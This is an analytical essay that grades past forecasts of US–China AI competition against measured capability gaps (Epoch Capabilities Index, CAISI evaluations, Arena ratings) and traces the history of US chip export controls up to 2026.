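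An alarm can also prevent the thing it predicts. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, the National Interest version of the Belfer Center essay, gives its purpose as to "sound an alarm". If China is still behind, Allison and Schmidt can reply, as the commission can, that Washington listened. That defence is sometimes correct, so a grader can't reject it outright. But a grader should accept it only if the author named the remedy beforehand, the government adopted it, and someone can show that it made a difference.

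Allison and Schmidt would have trouble using the October 2022 chip controls to excuse their claim about the AI lead, because they had also written that brain power mattered more than computing power. If losing access to chips is what kept China behind, they have an excuse for the first claim, but the second was wrong.

A prediction can also help bring itself about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of an arms race could help start one. Such a prediction still counts as "held" if it comes true, but it is weaker evidence of the author's foresight.

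Some details in a scenario are only decoration and should not be graded. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) mentions Kamala Harris's election in passing and describes a coalition of Mormons building its own internet. Neither happened. Nothing else in the story depends on either detail, so these misses should not count against Kokotajlo, and a lucky hit of the same kind should not count in his favor. However, an author could call every miss decoration afterwards, so any broader forecast behind a detail should still be graded. The Mormon internet was an example of one such forecast, that the internet would split into ideological camps with separate technology. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo conceded that this forecast had failed.

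### Credit for a correct guess

Someone who knows nothing about AI can make decent predictions by assuming that whatever is happening now will continue. An expert's forecast deserves credit only to the extent that it beats this method.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a claim-by-claim check of Kokotajlo's essay, uses a scale for this that the research group Arb had applied to famous futurists. Each claim gets 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty:

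1. People already generally knew it.
2. Experts agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but followed the trend.
4. It went beyond the trend, or was oddly detailed.
5. There was no trend to go on.

The method then multiplies the grade by the difficulty. This slightly over-rewards wild guesses, because a wrong claim scores zero however outlandish it was. Someone with nine absurd misses and one brilliant hit gets 2 × 5 = 10 points, the same as someone who correctly stated five things that everyone knew. It is safer to report the grade and the difficulty separately. The difficulty score is also subjective. The person who checked Kokotajlo's essay spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition.

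### Kokotajlo's "chip battle"

Kokotajlo wrote his essay in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI's policy team. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He told Collier that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims. If each of five claims has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it came true, the chance that all five come true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A grader should therefore split the story into separate claims and grade each one.

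One passage in the entry for 2024 contains five claims. In it, the United States and China are in a "chip battle", with export controls and tariffs, but the battle barely slows hardware progress. New factories end the chip shortage, and AI helps to design chips.

| Claim for 2024 | What happened | Grade | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China | Broad controls began on 7 October 2022 | Held in part | 3 |
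| The two countries have tariffs on each other's goods | In force since 2018 | Held | 1 |
| Hardware progress hardly slows | Better AI chips kept arriving | Held, for the world as a whole | 2 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Failed | 3 |
| AI chip design helps to prevent a slowdown | Kokotajlo gave no size for the effect | Not gradeable | – |

The grade for the export-control claim depends on how the claim is read. As a description of the world in 2024 it is true, since the controls were in force all year. But a reader of a year-by-year story naturally takes a new development to start in the year where it first appears. Collier read the claim that way, and so did Astral Codex Ten, whose *Introducing AI 2027* lists the date among the essay's errors. On this reading, Kokotajlo was at least 15 months late. He gave the governments more than two years to impose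 the controls, and Washington needed 14 months. "Held in part" seems fair, with a note that he underestimated the speed.

A reader of the news could see much of this in August 2021. The US Commerce Department had put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the department concluded in May 2020 that the listing had had an effect but had failed to achieve its goals, the kind of finding that leads to stricter rules. The department added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list in December 2020. By May 2021, the Chinese memory maker YMTC had spent two years with more than 800 people working full-time to remove American suppliers from its operations. CSET and the AI commission had already recommended controls on chipmaking equipment.

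Some kind of battle was therefore already under way when Kokotajlo wrote. But the early measures targeted particular companies, while those of October 2022 covered the whole country and, according to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, were meant to freeze China's most advanced chipmaking in place. That step surprised informed people. In an interview with the historian Chris Miller, reproduced by Tufts University, the interviewer admits to having been "pretty surprised" that Washington went so far. Predicting it a year ahead was speculative but on trend, so it rates a 3.

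Kokotajlo's tariff prediction deserves almost no credit, because he only had to assume that nobody would repeal existing tariffs. According to Acuity Trading's *US-China Chip War* (2023), the trade war that began in 2018 had put tariffs on about $550 billion of Chinese goods and $185 billion of American goods.

To grade the claim about hardware progress, we have to decide whose hardware it covers. Kokotajlo meant progress overall, and he was right about that. Nvidia announced the successor to its 2022 H100 in 2024, keeping the gap between generations at about two years. The grade doesn't cover Chinese chipmaking, which the controls were meant to slow.

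Kokotajlo's worst miss was on how fast chip factories would be built. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counts seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three looked able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated the pace, but added that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge by how much. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since become stricter, and its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* scores the numerical claims of his later scenario separately from its descriptions.

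The chip passage is weaker than the rest of the essay. In the 2025 check, 19 of the 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 were completely right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. These counts correct two addition errors in the check. The share completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

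### Kai-Fu Lee's ratios

Lee's *AI Superpowers* looks easier to grade because it has numbers. It divides AI into four "waves" and estimates the balance between China and the United States in each for 2018 and 2023, with China's share listed first.

| Wave | Examples | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending content and products | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Spotting bad loans, improving diagnoses | 10–90 | 30–70 |
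| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars, robots | 10–90 | 50–50 |

The claim has an actor, a date and a very precise threshold, but no measure. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, defines each wave by the data it uses and the jobs it does, but gives no way of measuring who is ahead. If the ratios are shares of a total, 10–90 means that the United States had nine times as much of something as China. That could be revenue, but it could hardly be accuracy if both countries' systems get most answers right.

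Lee doesn't supply the unit in his remarks elsewhere either. In an interview with McKinsey, he gave the United States "a leadership position" in internet AI, where the book rates the two countries as even. He also said the American lead in business AI would probably last five years or longer, while NYU Tandon reported two years.

So a grader has to pick a stand-in. Plenty exist, and people use all of the following to argue about who is ahead.

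- Patents: China filed six times as many generative-AI patents as the United States over a decade, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). That is 86–14.
- Computing capacity, by a Chinese count: the same study quotes a white paper from a Chinese government institute that gives China 39 percent of the world total and the United States 31. Between the two countries, that is 56–44.
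- AI supercomputers: *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China about 15 percent of world performance in March 2025 and the United States about 75, or 17–83.
- Size of the AI sector: The Wire China reported in early 2025 that China's was a quarter of America's, or 20–80.
- Private investment: Stanford University's AI Index put it at $7.8 billion in China and $67.2 billion in the United States in 2023, or 10–90.

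Only the investment figure is for 2023 exactly. The date matters especially for the supercomputer figures, because China's share in the same dataset was about 40 percent at the start of 2022. The researchers weren't sure, though, that the rise up to then was real. None of the counts is broken down by Lee's four waves.

In the next table, a forecast counts as held if the stand-in is within ten points of Lee's number, partly held if the gap is larger but the forecast put the right country ahead, and failed otherwise.

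| Stand-in | Internet (60–40) | Business (30–70) | Perception (80–20) | Autonomous (50–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 86–14 | Held in part | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Computing capacity, Chinese count, 56–44 | Held | Failed | Held in part | Held |
| AI supercomputers, 17–83 | Failed | Held in part | Failed | Failed |
| Size of AI sector, 20–80 | Failed | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Private investment, 10–90 | Failed | Held in part | Failed | Failed |

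Each of the four forecasts holds on at least one proxy measure and fails on another. Even the two measures of computing power put different countries ahead. An admirer of Lee could use the Chinese count of computing capacity and report two hits and a near miss, while a critic could use the supercomputer figures and report three failures. Measures that match the forecasts more closely might narrow this range, but they have their own problems. For example, counting industrial robots would put China well ahead in autonomous AI, but Lee (2021) wrote in *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead* that Chinese factories had the most robots in the world and that "their intelligence level is still rather low".

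The ratios therefore can't be graded. Lee should have named a unit, and the precision of the numbers suggests that he had one.

Lee's broader forecast that China would overtake the United States appeared in still more versions in 2018. In The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018), China takes the lead in five years. In *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), China has a "slight lead" in five years, with the United States still at least ten years ahead in basic research. In a Chinese-language talk about his firm's new fund, Lee said only that China could quite possibly pass the United States in five years, a claim no outcome can refute.

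In July 2021 he described his forecast as saying that China would "catch up" around 2023 "in terms of realizing industrial value", and he thought this was already coming true. His original 2018 forecast said that China would take the lead and didn't specify a measure, so the grade has to be based on that wording.

Lee was sometimes precise. In an interview with Oster, *China’s Kai-fu Lee on Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in AI*, he said that China trailed in self-driving vehicles by at least two to three years, and that the American lead "may very well go away in the next five years". The forecast is hedged, but it is stated in years, so a grader could check it by comparing when each country first let driverless taxis carry paying passengers.

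## Testing the lead claim: the measured capability gap

China has not passed the United States in AI, and by most measures it has not caught up. On the broadest index of AI capabilities, the best public model has been American since the record began in 2023. But the lead is short, and estimates of its size vary widely. Those from 2026 alone range from about six weeks to eleven months, and others are given as percentages, which make the gap look even smaller. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the estimates are made.

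### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Any one benchmark covers only a few skills, and it stops being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D*, the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope *α*, which describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Each model gets a single capability number *C*. Its predicted score on a benchmark is

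1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores at once. A model doesn't have to take every test. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI used the index to measure the gap in time. For each day since 2023, its analysts took the best Chinese model available and measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

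No Chinese model has taken the top score since. The scores Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 show that thirteen models set records in the two years since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

### What the government testers found

In April 2026, US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model, through nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI 2026). CAISI's statistical method is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler, with the same slope for every task. DeepSeek V4 performed at about the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The percentages below are shares of tasks solved, and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's latest model at the time.

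| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
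| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96% | 96% |

The two models are close on six of the tests and far apart on the other three.

Two months later the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and matches Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. The lag was therefore six months overall and four in hacking, the field where DeepSeek V4 had done worst.

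*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. The tests covered only hacking. One was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the top models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers called the results preliminary, but the gap is large, and it comes from the same week in which commentators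 were asking whether China had caught up.

### Turning points into months

A difference in ECI scores can be converted into months if the top score rises steadily. In Epoch AI's table from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 145.28, a difference of 8.71. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is 8.71 × 12/14, or about 7.5 months.

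This estimate is less solid than it looks. By September 2026, Epoch AI had more test results and had revised the scores to 153.06 for Gemini 3 Pro and 143.82 for Qwen3-Max, which makes the gap 7.9 months. The revision also put another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, above Qwen3-Max, at 146.11. Kimi K2 Thinking came out twelve days before Gemini 3 Pro, so it is the right model to compare, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over it is 6.0 months.

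The error bars matter more. In the late-2025 table, the plausible range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.81 to 153.20. The bottom of that range would put it a year behind Gemini 3 Pro, and the top less than a month behind. Most models have narrower ranges, but the estimates still aren't precise enough to support quoting the gap to a tenth of a month.

The conversion from points to months also depends on the speed of progress. Before the reasoning models, the top score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 8.71 points would equal a lag of more than 17 months. A country that stayed seven months behind throughout was 3.5 points behind at the old pace and about 8 at the new one. Chinese developers had to more than double their rate of improvement to keep the lag constant.

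### Two meanings of "behind"

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that most reports mix up. (The author is a pseudonymous analyst.) The backward-looking one asks how old the American model is that a new Chinese model equals. The forward-looking one asks how long China will need to match a given American model.

Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.33 points, which places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind OpenAI on the day it was announced. scaling01 placed it between the same two models using a preliminary score almost two points lower.

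The backward-looking gap falls suddenly when a new best Chinese model launches, then grows until the next one. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was about seven months by Epoch AI's rule. Kimi K3's launch the next day cut it to less than four and a half. By 1 September it had grown back to almost six, though no American company had set a new record in the meantime. The gap is therefore always smallest at launch, which is also when journalists write about it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after Kimi K3.

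The forward-looking question already has an answer for older American models. The next table applies it to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and counts an American model as matched when a Chinese model has an equal or higher central score.

| US model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
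| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 5.9 |

The completed waits average a little over seven months, and the recent ones are mostly shorter than those for o3 and GPT-5, but future waits may be longer. The hardest model to match was Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, which the public couldn't use and for which scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161. If the Chinese frontier keeps to its trend, it will reach that score in March 2027, eleven months later. If Moonshot or Z.ai keeps to its own steeper trend, the wait will be just under nine months.

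### How 2.7 percent and eight months can both be right

According to Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes the Index's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed" and adds that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Index's finding and CAISI's eight-month figure, which comes from tests run in April, can both be right.

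The 2.7 percent is a gap in ratings from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). If the leader is rated 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and the leader should win 56 percent of the votes against the runner-up, which is a real but small advantage.

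The percentage means very little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent with no change in the votes. Here is the same calculation on three scales.

| Comparison | Points | Percent of the leader's score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026, if the leader has 1,500 | About 40 | 2.7 | – |
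| ECI, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5.15 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| ECI, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 8.71 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| CAISI, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 | 37 | About 8 |

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. That gap is clearly not closed, yet the lag in months is nearly the same as for the pair that are 5.7 percent apart.

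The measured gap also depends on the test. Arena voters mostly judge single answers, and Chinese models are good at those. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026; roughly, "Judging the 2026 gap between Chinese and American large models") relies more on download figures and users' experience than on benchmarks. It describes Chinese models as level or nearly level with American ones in everyday Chinese conversation, reading documents and making short videos. It also describes them losing track and making errors on programming jobs that last for hours and involve many files, and the writer expects them to need another one to two years to catch up.

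Developers also choose which test results to publish. Moonshot published 35 for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tests measure vision or agentic work, and none covers hacking, very long documents or serious mathematics. On a hard set of maths problems that Epoch AI ran, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Artificial Analysis, which ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, gives 58 percent of its index to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and on that index the lag is only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

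Benchmarks also differ in whether they are public or private. Developers can train on a public test, either deliberately or because its questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. Public tests therefore probably overstate the capabilities of most Chinese models, since nearly all the leading ones are open-weight. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* makes a similar correction and finds Kimi K3 about as good in practice as expected for a Chinese model of its size.

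The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can change the measured gap by months, even with the same scores. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up if random variation in the test results could plausibly explain its lower score. When it required the open model to score higher, the average gap rose to six months. The uncertainty is just as large for single models. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70, so its lag on launch day could have been anywhere from under three months to about seven, even if the American scores were exactly right.

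Finally, all these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. A commenter in the discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months "when you don't count Mythos", and another replied that the best internal model is what matters in a race. The reply is fair if the question is who would reach a dangerous capability first. But the older scenarios mostly described products and national standing, which the best public models measure better. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, though scaling01 thinks American ones spend longer on safety testing, perhaps a month.

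### The case against CAISI's number

CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest, because its boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, has publicly claimed a large gap, which gives the agency a reason to find one. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, a press release from NIST, its parent agency, quoted Lutnick as saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

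CAISI doesn't seem to have exaggerated the gap, though. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Most importantly, Epoch AI, which has no such boss, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.24 points, just below GPT-5's 150, which is where CAISI put it. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 slightly higher than Epoch AI, which scores it below GPT-5.2.

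A different problem is that outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built itself and had not yet described in detail. DeepSeek's own report put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The six-month difference between that and CAISI's estimate comes mainly from the three tests at the top of the table above. Those tests also count for a lot, because CAISI weights the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. If only the nine tests counted, these three would carry half the weight, while each maths test would carry a fifteenth.

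This complaint is reasonable, and different weights would produce a different lag, but they wouldn't obviously be better. Both models score between 96 and 100 percent on the maths tests, so those tests couldn't reveal a gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built the abstract puzzles. Keeping a test secret is the only way to stop developers from training their models for it.

A third objection is that CAISI gives all the models the same simple agent software and the same limits on how much they can write, although a developer might get more out of its own model with its own tools. But CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check its setup. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's special maths prompt, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. In the July tests, however, the American models ran with some safeguards switched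 off, in versions that ordinary customers can't get. That is the right way to measure capability, but a customer who wanted help with security work might have noticed a smaller gap.

The best objection to the eight-month estimate is that another Chinese model may have been better than DeepSeek V4, which CAISI called only the most capable one it had evaluated. Epoch AI gives 151.00 points to Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier, and by Epoch's own rule that puts China about five months behind at the end of April. The two models' intervals overlap, so this isn't certain. Still, eight months is a sound estimate for DeepSeek V4 but probably too high for China as a whole.

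### October to December 2026

China Daily reported on 9 October that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial data company, put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. This is the newest measurement and the lowest on record. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the same analysts found 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, and suggests that they use LiveBench, a public collection of tests. The narrowing is believable because the ECI also shows it over the summer. The 3 percent figure has the same problems as the other percentages, and it doesn't include any American model released since.

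Forecasts from late November suggest that Chinese models may instead fall behind. They followed new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the restrictions are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

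A nine-month lag is plausible on those terms. If every new model is equally close to the frontier at launch, doubling the time between launches from six months to twelve adds three months to the average lag, raising it from about six months to about nine. But this assumes that every leading Chinese developer slows down as much as Moonshot fears in the worst case, and nobody has measured the gap widening yet.

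### Where China is ahead

China leads on several measures, and a writer who had predicted in 2018 that it would lead on one of them could claim success today. Chinese open-weight models made up about 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the year before Huxiu's article. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. These figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they exaggerate the Chinese share of all use. ChatGPT is still far ahead among consumers worldwide.

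Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building web pages when it came out, ahead of every American model. Stanford's AI Index also puts China first in AI publications and in newly installed industrial robots. A country that publishes more research and automates more factories may get more out of AI than one with a slightly better chatbot. But these measures show how widely a country studies and uses the technology, and most texts that predicted a Chinese lead meant more than that.

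### Grading the lead claim

These grades use the thresholds set out earlier, with separate rows for the State Council's targets and Schmidt's paraphrase of them.

| Claim | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overall technology and use "in step with globally advanced levels" (State Council) | 2020 | Held in part |
| China has caught up (Schmidt's paraphrase of the plan) | 2020 | Failed |
| China possibly level, but not ahead (Schmidt's own forecast) | Late 2022 | Held in part |
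| China in the lead (Lee, as The Register reported him) | 2023 | Failed |
| "Some technologies and applications" world-leading (State Council) | 2025 | Held |
| China better than the United States (Schmidt's paraphrase) | 2025 | Failed |
| Narrow US lead, then China catches up and quickly passes (Allison and Schmidt) | About 2025 | Failed |
| China the "primary AI innovation center" (State Council) | 2030 | Unresolved |
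| China surpasses the United States (AI commission) | 2031 | Unresolved |

The evidence for 2020 is the thinnest, since the ECI starts in 2023. China was already strong in face recognition and mobile payments, so the State Council gets partial credit, but no Chinese developer released a language model of GPT-3's size that year. Lee's date is easier to test because the index covers it. In November 2023 the best Chinese model on the index was Yi-34B, from Lee's own company 01.AI, with 117 points. GPT-4, released eight months earlier, had 126.

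The two main sources agree for 2025. Epoch AI's scores put China six to eight months behind in November. That month CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model it knew of, and found it worse at hacking and programming tasks than GPT-5 and even Claude Opus 4, which dated from the previous May. Kimi beat both on one maths test. China clearly met the State Council's 2025 target for "some technologies", because the best open-weight models in the world were Chinese by then, but the target was easy because the phrase could cover almost anything. The other half of the target, breakthroughs in basic theory, has no measure, so it can't be graded.

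Allison and Schmidt deserve some credit for the first half of their forecast, since the American lead remained after five years and had become narrow. The chip controls of 2022 may explain why the second half did not come true.

Whether China will meet the 2030 target is unusually hard to predict. On 1 September 2026 the best Chinese model was 5.15 ECI points behind the best American one. To draw level by the end of 2030, Chinese developers would have to improve by about 1.2 points a year more than American ones, who have been adding 14 points a year. A difference of less than a tenth in the rate of progress could therefore decide whether China catches up, and no one can forecast rates that accurately. Such forecasts are also fragile. In scaling01's trend lines, China takes the lead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never does on the ECI. On innovation, China Daily reports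 that Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks China still needs more homegrown breakthroughs.

### The opposite mistake

Many people expected China to stay far behind, but the numbers supported them only for a while. In the spring of 2024, after China had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, a long American lead looked like a safe prediction. In January 2025, however, DeepSeek's R1 scored between two OpenAI models, the four-month-old o1-mini and the one-month-old o1.

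Public figures have both overstated and understated the gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. On the ECI, the gap was never as long as two years, and since R1 it has usually been longer than three months. Lutnick's "far behind" was also an overstatement. When he said it, the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the frontier, and they were closer by the following summer.

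A forecast that the United States would keep a lead of two years or more would have failed, as Lee's did. The older texts contain few such forecasts, partly because sceptics rarely wrote scenarios. China followed about half a year behind the United States and kept following as progress sped up. Schmidt's 2017 forecast came closest of the older ones.

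## Testing the resource claim: chip export controls and their effects

Kai-Fu Lee thought data would decide the AI contest, while researchers at CSET thought chips would. From 2022 the US government withheld advanced chips from China but left China's data alone, which made the controls a rough test of the two views. If Lee was right, China's lead in data should have let it manage well enough with ordinary chips, whereas CSET's view implied that Chinese AI would suffer.

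The export controls were a messy test of the resource claim because Washington changed the rules nearly every year, many chips reached Chinese developers anyway, and from 2025 Beijing itself turned some away.

### From one company to a whole country

The first measures targeted single companies. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC in Taiwan, so in 2020 BIS extended the requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. That December it also listed the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and made licences hardest to get for equipment used only to make chips of 10 nanometres or smaller. This left a gap, because older lithography machines can also print finer patterns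 if a factory repeats the step several times, though at a higher cost and with more defects. SMIC now mass-produces 7-nanometre chips that way.

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered all of China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing power of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing power was measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. BIS also restricted tools for Chinese factories that made advanced memory or processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and Americans needed a licence to help such factories.

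The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering one number. It sold China the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of its best chips but slower links between chips. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and the BIS measure of processing power, which the agency later named total processing performance (TPP).

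| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

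### Repairs and reversals

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed threshold and added a measure of processing power per area of silicon, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The stated purpose was to keep China from technologies it could use to "modernize its military capabilities". Under the revision, a firm headquartered in China has also needed a licence for advanced chips since 17 November 2023, even for a subsidiary in another country, as BIS (2026) confirmed in later guidance.

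BIS next revised the controls in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A "foreign direct product" rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS used it to cover more chipmaking tools, and also added high-bandwidth memory to the controlled items. The memory limit may now hurt Huawei more than any other, though it got less attention than the limits on processors.

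Nvidia answered the 2023 revision with the H20, a much weaker processor with fast links to other chips. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department required a licence to export them in April 2025. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars in inventory. In July the department let sales resume, and Beijing then restricted imports.

Much the same happened with the H200, a far better chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved it to case-by-case review in January. BIS required an independent laboratory to test every shipment, and applicants had to list any remote users from China and several other countries. Despite these strict conditions, the offer looked generous because, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

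Hardly any firms could take up the offer to buy H200s, because the American conditions required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told firms to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. The newsletter AI Central describes the resulting stalemate at customs and reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

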